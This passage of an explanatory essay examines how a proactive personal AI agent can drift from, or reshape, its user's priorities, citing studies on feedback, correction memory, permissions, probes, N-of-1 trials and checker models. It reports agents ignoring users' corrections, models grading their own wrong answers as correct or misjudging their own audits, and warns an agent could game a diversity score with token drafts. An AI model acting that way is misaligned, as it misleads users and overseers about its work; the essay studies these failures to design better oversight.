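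In a study by Zhang and colleagues, participants found proactive suggestions less intrusive when the suggestions were non-directive and had a light visual presence. Wording a question neutrally may therefore also make it less annoying.

### When Dana says B and does A

Suppose Dana answers "B" every Monday and then spends most of the week on A. Economists would call her answer a stated preference and her behavior a revealed preference, and the agent's designer has to decide how much to trust each.

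Twitter is a large example of the gap between what users engage with and what they say they want. Its algorithm used engagement, such as clicks and replies, to choose which posts to show them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared those posts with the ones users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users didn't prefer the political posts it chose, and they said such posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

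An agent that learns from Dana's log can make the same mistake, because her log also records what she reacts to. But stated preferences are an imperfect guide too. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the result contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more material that agreed with users' existing views. People also describe themselves as they would like to be. Dana may say B every Monday because she thinks she ought to care about that project. She will also predict her own future wants poorly.

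The agent shouldn't automatically trust either the log or Dana's statement over the other. The log is weak evidence if A had a deadline or the agent had written drafts for it, and the statement is weak evidence if Dana made it in passing or in reply to a leading question. If the mismatch persists, it is worth asking Dana why, since the agent can't tell from outside whether she is avoiding B, stuck with obligations to A, or back on A by choice. The agent could ask, "You named B on the last four Mondays, but most of your time went to A. Is that how you want it?" This is more pointed than an open question, but it relies on what Dana herself said and did, provided the agent has left its own edits out of the count.

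### Buttons that did little

Users can also correct a system without waiting for it to ask. Microsoft's guidelines recommend letting people give feedback during normal use. Most recommenders have had feedback buttons for years, though pressing one may not change much.

Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension added a button to each video for rejecting it. For some volunteers, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, while for a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with the control group, these are the shares of unwanted recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented:

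| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube has changed since 2022, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They also depend on Mozilla's judgement of which videos were similar, and YouTube could reasonably treat "not interested" as a comment on one video. An agent faces the same ambiguity when Dana deletes a draft for A. She may mean that the draft is bad, that she has no time today, or that she has finished with A. YouTube's most effective button was also the one with the clearest scope, so an agent could offer similarly clear choices when she rejects a draft, such as "not this one", "not this week" and "stop working on A".

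### Making one correction last

A clear correction may have no lasting effect. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identified 142 cases in 32 long transcripts of people working with coding agents where an agent had gone against a user's correction. It then built 19 new tasks with 29 checks of whether an agent respected such preferences. Across six models, agents passed 31.6% of the checks when they knew nothing of the preferences, 42.5% with the memory system Mem0, 55% when given every rule in writing, and 54% when given only the relevant rules. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan but failed to follow it.

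The remedy turns each correction into a rule with a check. When a user objects to something, a language model decides whether the objection should apply beyond the current task, and where. It compares the new rule with existing ones and revises or replaces them where necessary. A second step writes a check that states when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. The system tries the check on invented examples before using it. If the check fails in a later task, the system can block the action or send the work back for revision. In the 19 tasks, rules with these checks raised the pass rate to 70.1%.

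The researchers then tested the whole system on two benchmarks with three simulated users, who gave corrections during a learning phase and none afterwards. These are the percentages of preference checks that agents violated in the second phase:

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
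| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

TellOnce did best in every row, but with GPT-5.6 Sol on MemoryArena, its lead over PGMem, another memory system, was no larger than the variation between users. Task scores stayed about the same.

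If Dana said "don't draft for A unless I ask", a check like this could stop the nightly drafts even if a note elsewhere still listed A as her focus. But TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. That suits "clean up temporary files", which Dana will probably want forever, but not "always put A first", which she would have to remember to cancel in June. Zhou and colleagues tested only corrections that stayed valid, so their results can't show how often an agent would enforce an expired one. Agents are told that a user's current instructions override learned rules, but on most nights Dana gives none.

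### What users can see and delete

Dana could spot an outdated belief herself if the product showed it to her. Google recently added a memory summary to Gemini that shows the chatbot's information about a user in one window (Ellis, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, 2026). Users of Anthropic's Claude can edit or delete items in its memory and choose whether it includes sensitive topics (Bonifacic, *How to edit Claude's memory*, 2026).

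ChatGPT's controls are more detailed, and they matter for dots because a dot starts from ChatGPT's memory. Besides the memory summary, ChatGPT may list sources under a response, such as the past chat or email that shaped it, and users can sometimes mark a source as not relevant. Dana could use this provenance to find out why her agent still treats A as a priority, though the list may be incomplete.

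Removing a belief takes more work than correcting it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory completely to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other copy in the summary, other chats, files or connected apps. Turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Records of Dana's months of work on A would remain in all those places.

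There is also a button labelled "Don't mention this again", which reduces references to a piece of information without deleting the source. This could help, because an agent that stops bringing up A gets less biased evidence from Dana. But it could do harm if the agent still acted on the belief, since she would no longer see anything to correct.

All these pages show statements the agent has written down. Dana would learn much more from "Main project: A. Last confirmed by you in March. 140 drafts since then, all by the agent" than from "Focus: A". But she would still have to open the page, and she has little reason to while the agent's drafts are good.

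### Permissions that run out

Dana does decide what her agent may do. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, described a new dot that could at first reach only its own cloud computer and asked for more access as tasks required it. After a few days of use, Voorhees found these requests natural rather than annoying.

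OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels of standing permission for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Users with some personal accounts can also answer a single request with "Always allow". The page mentions no end date for any of these. A permission that Dana grants in March because she cares about A therefore still applies in December, unless she changes it in the settings.

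If permissions expired, the user's silence would stop the work instead of letting it continue. Suppose she authorised nightly work on A for 30 days. The agent would have to ask again after that, and would stop if she didn't answer. Work she no longer wanted would continue for 15 days on average, however sure the agent was that she still wanted it.

The end date has to come from the calendar or the project, not from disuse. Android withdraws permissions from apps that people haven't opened for a few months. A similar rule would never stop the nightly drafts, because the agent uses its permission every night.

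Expiry can also stop work that Dana still wants. A 30-day permission would lapse long before the next charity audit in March, and a lapsed permission to pay a bill could cost her money. A designer could match the period to the task. Permission for a trip could end with the trip, and permission for project A could end with the current grant, when Dana would have to think about the project anyway. After a permission lapses, the agent could still read and send reminders instead of stopping altogether.

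### Clicking yes, and being asked too often

People may renew permissions without reading them. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. If Dana renewed the work on A without thinking half the time, unwanted drafts would continue for 45 days on average instead of 15. If she did so 80% of the time, the average would be 135 days, which is a serious weakness but still better than no end date. The bigger danger is that the agent might count each careless renewal as new evidence that she cares about A, so it should treat a renewal only as permission to act.

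It would help if she couldn't renew a permission with just a "yes". The agent could ask her to divide next month's nights between her projects, starting from a blank form. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for permissions that commit a lot of work.

The agent can also ask too often. If Dana had 20 standing tasks and spent 5 minutes a month on each, she would spend 100 minutes a month managing an assistant she got to save time. She would also start to ignore its questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 16 people wrote for a week with AI partners that offered unprompted suggestions. Participants had chosen what kind of help each partner should give and when, but they still often ignored the suggestions to keep their flow. They did use some to get new ideas and to monitor their own writing.

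That result suggests that people will put up with an assistant that speaks first if they can easily ignore it. It also suggests that the agent shouldn't treat being ignored as consent. But a week is too short to learn whether people would tire of such an assistant, and a suggestion about a text on the screen is easier to judge than a question about one's priorities. The participants also treated setting up their partners as planning ahead, which works less well over months, as their needs change in ways they didn't foresee.

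A fixed budget is probably the best compromise. With one scheduled question a week, the agent should check the belief that directs the most work and has gone longest without evidence from Dana herself. By December, that would be the belief that A is her priority, however confident the agent was in it. The agent shouldn't use the question on the belief it is least sure of, because the ordinary 8.3% rule already covers that case.

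## How can drift be detected with evidence the agent has not shaped?

To find the belief that has gone longest without evidence from Dana, the agent must know which evidence came from her. It can ask her, but she can't answer questions every day, and months of the agent's drafts may have influenced her answers. The agent can also remove some of its influence on the evidence by separating her work from its own, trying neglected options at random, stopping its help for a while, or letting something else check its notes.

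### Who made this entry?

Cursor's *Agent Trace*, a specification for recording who wrote each piece of a program's code, labels the author as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The same labels would suit Dana's log. When the agent estimates her priorities, it would count her entries in full, ignore its own, and give mixed and unknown ones less weight.

The agent's notes need labels too, since many of them start as guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) proposes marking each belief as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. The memory system in *Reglos* (2026) keeps the source messages for every fact and records whether the fact is the user's own belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. It also stores when the fact holds and when the system learned it. With those two dates, the agent could see that it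 last heard about A from Dana in March.

Many systems lose this information when they update a memory. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact, and that Memobase deletes its sources. Summarising also removes hedges. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that two memory products turned a casual, hedged remark about someone's access rights into a confident statement in all five wordings tested. The label should therefore sit in a separate field that the language model can't rewrite.

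*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such labels, using six models in 60 simulated sessions of office work. The system marked the user's statements as trusted and anything from outside documents as untrusted. When it merged notes on the same topic, it gave the merged note the lowest trust level of its parts, so the user's own answers became untrusted and later expired. The three most cautious models then kept asking questions, and 189 of their 414 exchanges with the user concerned a detail the user had already supplied.

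Keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart stopped the repetition. Each outside fact then required one exchange with the user. These exchanges came to 14% of requests in a test where the simulated user always knew the right answer. Dana's agent should likewise keep "A, according to Dana in March" separate from "A, inferred from recent activity".

A label also has to change what the agent does. When Llama 4 Maverick had only untrusted notes to go on, it acted on them in 347 of 349 cases, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The program around the model should therefore discount untrusted notes. Even then, labels help only if they distinguish true records from false ones, as Chen and colleagues found.

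### When Dana edits a draft lightly

Suppose the agent writes two pages for A, and Dana changes one sentence and sends them. This shows that she approved of the pages, but it is weak evidence that she would have chosen to do the work.

In the experiments behind *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, people seldom edited the AI-written paragraphs and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. Most disliked AI's tendency to make opinions seem more extreme, but warning them about it didn't reliably change how often they edited. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, to sound like themselves. The edited texts were still closer in style to the AI's writing than to the participants' unassisted writing, but participants thought they represented their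 own style just as well.

The agent could give such a draft a smaller likelihood ratio. Say Dana would send a lightly edited draft for A 60% of the time if A were her priority, and still 40% of the time if B were, because the draft is already written and somebody is waiting for it. Sending it then multiplies the odds that A is her priority by 1.5, while a day of her own work on A multiplies them by 4. A better record would credit the draft to the agent and the changes to Dana. If she adds a paragraph about next year's plans for A, that paragraph is stronger evidence of her priorities than the two pages the agent wrote.

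The agent should also record what prompted Dana's work, so that it can give less weight to the hours she spends correcting its drafts. The files she opens before reading the agent's messages are better evidence of her priorities, though earlier drafts can influence which files she opens.

### Trying B at random

The agent can find out how Dana would receive drafts for B by using a *probe*, which is an action it chooses at random, or contrary to its current belief, to learn what she wants.

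As with the police patrols, the agent then has to correct for how often it tried each option. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, do this with *inverse-propensity weighting*, which divides each result by the probability that the system would try that option:

estimated average = (1/N) × sum of (result / probability of trying it)

N is the number of occasions on which the system could have tried the option, and the sum covers the occasions on which it did. If the system had a 0.05 probability of trying the option, the result counts 1/0.05 = 20 times, because it represents that occasion and 19 similar ones on which the system did something else. The estimate is right on average, whichever options the system tends to choose, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

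Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film ratings, using a data set in which they knew every rating. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones, as happens when people rate films they like. They then compared two sets of predictions that each wrongly gave five stars to some films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the set that did this to one-star films and 0.026 for the set that did it to four-star films. A plain average over the revealed ratings put these errors at 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

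The method works only if the probabilities are right, as *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) warns, so the agent should log each probability when it makes the choice. A language model instructed to "try B now and then" will do so with an unknown probability. Ordinary code should therefore make the random draw and pass the result to the model.

The weights matter most when the probabilities vary. Suppose the agent makes ten decisions a day and probes B on 5% of weekday decisions and 20% of those at weekends, when Dana has more time. She uses 40% of the weekday drafts for B and 80% of the weekend ones. An average week has 2.5 weekday probes and 4 weekend probes, so the unweighted share of drafts she uses is 65%. Weighting each probe by the inverse of its probability, 20 for weekdays and 5 for weekends, gives 51%, the share she would have used if the agent had drafted for B every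 time.

### Thirty probes in two months

With ten decisions a day for 60 days and a steady 5% probe rate, the agent makes 600 decisions and about 30 probes. If Dana uses about half of the drafts for B, the standard error of that share is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09

The 95% margin is about 0.18, so the true share could plausibly be from 0.32 to 0.68. That is precise enough to reveal a large reversal. If Dana used 20% of such drafts in the spring and uses 80% now, the difference is more than six standard errors. But a shift from 50% to 60% would probably go unnoticed. The agent would need about 200 probes to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take 13 months.

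Chance also affects the number of probes. If the agent happens to make 36 and Dana uses 18, the formula gives 18 × 20 / 600 = 0.6, although she used exactly half. Schnabel and colleagues describe a *self-normalised* version that divides by the total of the weights instead of by N, which gives 18/36 = 0.5 here. This version has a small bias but usually varies less. With these numbers, its standard error would be about 0.09, compared with about 0.13 for the original formula.

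Probing more often would help, but if the agent probed in 20% of its decisions, it would do a lot of work it thinks Dana doesn't want. Its drafts for B will also be rougher at first, so it should compare her use of them with her use of similar drafts for B earlier in the year, not with her use of polished drafts for A.

### What the agent shouldn't randomise

A probe should be low-stakes and easy to undo. The agent can probe with background research, drafts or the order of items in a summary. It shouldn't probe by sending messages, spending money, deleting files or declining meetings, or by doing anything that affects Dana's health, her legal position or other people. Leaving something out can also do harm, so the agent shouldn't hide an urgent email to see whether she notices it's missing.

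The agent can reduce the risk by offering a new option alongside the usual one, such as a draft for B beside the draft for A. If Dana picks up the draft for B, that is good evidence that she wants it, but if she doesn't, she may just be following habit.

Because of these limits, probes might reveal which drafts Dana likes to receive but not which project she would protect if she had to cancel one. To learn that, the agent would have to ask her.

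### Weeks without the agent

If the drafts have made Dana care more about A, she may sincerely reject every probe for B. To detect induced change, the agent needs to know how her priorities would have developed on their own, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. Nobody can observe that directly, but periods without the agent's help give the closest approximation.

Medicine uses *N-of-1 trials* to make this kind of comparison within one person. A single patient alternates between a treatment and a comparison, often in the pattern ABAB, where A and B are the two conditions (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025, *N-of-1 trials in clinical research*). Randomising the order keeps the treatment from coinciding with some other change in the patient's life. The sample size is the number of periods or measurements.

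For Dana, the agent would work as usual in one condition. In the other, it could still pay bills and send reminders but wouldn't help with A or B. Each pair of periods would include one of each condition, in random order. The chance of every pair coming out as expected by luck would be 1 in 4 with two pairs and 1 in 32 with five. Five pairs of two-week periods would take 20 weeks.

Dana's existing record can't replace such a trial. It is a before-and-after record, so it contains only one switch, however many days it covers. If she spent 30% of her time on A in June and 60% in December, the agent might be responsible, but so might a year-end funding deadline. De Carvalho and colleagues warn that time trends like this can lead to wrong conclusions. They also warn about autocorrelation, in which one measurement influences the next. A standard test that treats each day as independent can therefore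 exaggerate the evidence.

### When the effects outlast the drafts

A trial also has to deal with *carry-over*, when one treatment still has an effect as the next begins. The usual solution is a washout period with no treatment. Researchers can also disregard the start of each period, but *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* notes that this relies on untestable assumptions about how long the carry-over lasts, and that a single trial with few switches gives little data for estimating it. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* suggests that randomly varying period lengths might help.

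Carry-over could be severe for Dana. Say the agent has raised her share of time on A from 0.3 to 0.6, and without its help she moves a tenth of the remaining way back each week:

| Weeks without help | Share of time on A | Part of the agent's effect that has worn off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.43 | 57% |
| 22 | 0.33 | 90% |

A two-week break would reveal only a fifth of the effect. Ten 22-week periods would reveal most of it, but they would take more than four years, and Dana would change for other reasons in that time. N-of-1 trials are therefore better suited to quick effects, such as whether a morning draft changes what she does that day, than to slow changes in what she values.

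Dana would also know when the agent was off, so her expectations could affect the result. And she couldn't treat a holiday as a trial period, because she would choose its date for reasons that also affect her work.

### Holding out a thousand users

A company with many users can measure slow effects without switching anyone back and forth. It can withhold a feature from a random group for a year or more and compare that group with everyone else. This is called a *long-term holdout*.

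*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers what 15 online platforms had learned about long experiments. Facebook once stopped using some quality signals, such as its penalty for clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts who took part thought such reversals were rare. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months.

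Effects often grow over time. In an experiment that varied the number of adverts on the music service Pandora, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Researchers who estimated the long-term effects from ordinary usage data often got biased answers, sometimes in the wrong direction. An agent company therefore couldn't safely replace a holdout with a comparison of heavy and light users.

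*SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, observes that companies often run long holdouts and end them without learning anything. It recommends running a holdout only with a clear objective, such as when a company strongly believes that users will respond differently over time. Proactive drafting seems to meet that test. But the company would have to ask both groups about their priorities, because platforms usually track business outcomes such as activity and revenue. The company would also learn only the average effect, not the effect on Dana.

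### Why a stronger model may not catch the mistake

The agent could also have a second, more capable language model check its user model, but *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that this hardly helps if the second model has no new evidence.

They had models answer factual questions, grade their own answers and store both. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers then used various checks to lower the grades of doubtful answers in Haiku's memory, and measured how well the new grades correlated with the truth, where 1 would be perfect:

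| Check | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| None (Haiku's own grades) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.06 |
| Three GPT-5.4 models, averaged | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.32 |
| Check against retrieved outside evidence | 0.81 |
| True answers | 0.97 |

The stronger models tended to make mistakes on the same answers as Haiku. Asadolahi and colleagues express this by writing the checker's error as β × b plus independent noise, where b is the error in the agent's own grade. The largest share of the variation in b that a checker can remove is

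(1 − β)² × Var(b) / [(1 − β)² × Var(b) + Var(noise)]

If the noise has a quarter of b's variance, a checker can remove 80% of the variation when its errors are independent (β = 0), about 26% when β = 0.7, and none when β = 1.

A check can detect mistakes without using the correct answer. In a second experiment, an agent wrote database queries and learned from its earlier attempts, which it graded itself. The researchers flagged any stored query that crashed, returned nothing useful or searched for a name that wasn't in the question, and lowered its grade. The flags were right about 90% of the time. Averaged over two runs, accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with the agent's own grades and 56.9% with the adjusted grades.

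The first experiment probably overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the questions were very hard for Haiku. Only 15 of the 144 answers it trusted in the correction test were right. Looking things up also works better for facts than for Dana's priorities.

### A checker that sees only Dana's evidence

A second model can still be useful if it gets the right evidence. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for personalised texts, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether the three facts supported each claim in the texts. It rated 35% to 49% of the claims as unsupported, depending on the model that wrote them, and it agreed with a human on 95% of a sample of 400.

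The models' audits of their own texts were a poor guide to which model to trust. Qwen3-8B marked 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge marked 49%. Kimi-K2.5 marked 58% of its own, while the judge marked 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer problems tended to have more, though with so few models the size of this relationship is very uncertain. The writing tasks also made it easy for models to invent claims. When models were asked instead to list what they could infer and link each point to evidence, the judge marked fewer than 5% of the points as incorrect.

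This judge probably did better than the ones Asadolahi and colleagues tested because its task was easier. It only had to check whether a claim followed from three facts it was given, while the others' task required knowing the answer.

A separate model could list Dana's priorities using only her own entries, preferably unprompted ones. A program could then compare that list with the agent's and ask Dana about any differences. The separate model wouldn't inherit the note "focus: A", but it could still misread her in the same way as the agent, for example by mistaking a deadline for a preference. And if the agent had already changed what she did unprompted, both lists would include A.

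### What to track over months

A single check can miss a slow change, so a designer should follow several measures over time. Each has a blind spot:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by age of belief, from Dana's answers about a random sample | Old beliefs that have gone stale | Induced change, which makes a wrong belief accurate |
| Share of beliefs with recent evidence made by Dana | Beliefs that rest on the agent's own work | Work of hers that the drafts prompted; it also flags yearly duties that are still valid |
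| Rate at which Dana rejects or reverses the agent's work | Open disagreement | Mistakes she lets pass, and work the agent never offers |
| Diversity of the work attempted | Narrowing towards one project | Whether she wants it narrow |
| Share of beliefs removed each month | Notes that only accumulate | Whether the agent removed the right ones |

The diversity measure could be the effective number of projects, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of work. An even split between A and B gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

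In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, with two invented users and eight rounds of conversation, the five models that accumulated beliefs fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 kept the belief "urban professional lifestyle" after a user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The models had instructions to keep earlier beliefs, which partly explains the low rates. Two other models removed 70% to 82% a round, so a high rate may only mean that an agent forgets indiscriminately.

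In December, Dana's agent could score very well on two of these measures, because it correctly believes she wants A and she rarely rejects a draft. But she last confirmed that belief in March, almost all the evidence since then came from the agent or from work it prompted, and the effective number of projects is close to 1. These figures don't prove that the agent changed what she wants, but they are a good reason to probe B or pause the drafts. Someone other than the agent should calculate them, because an agent that had to keep its diversity score up could do so with token drafts for B.
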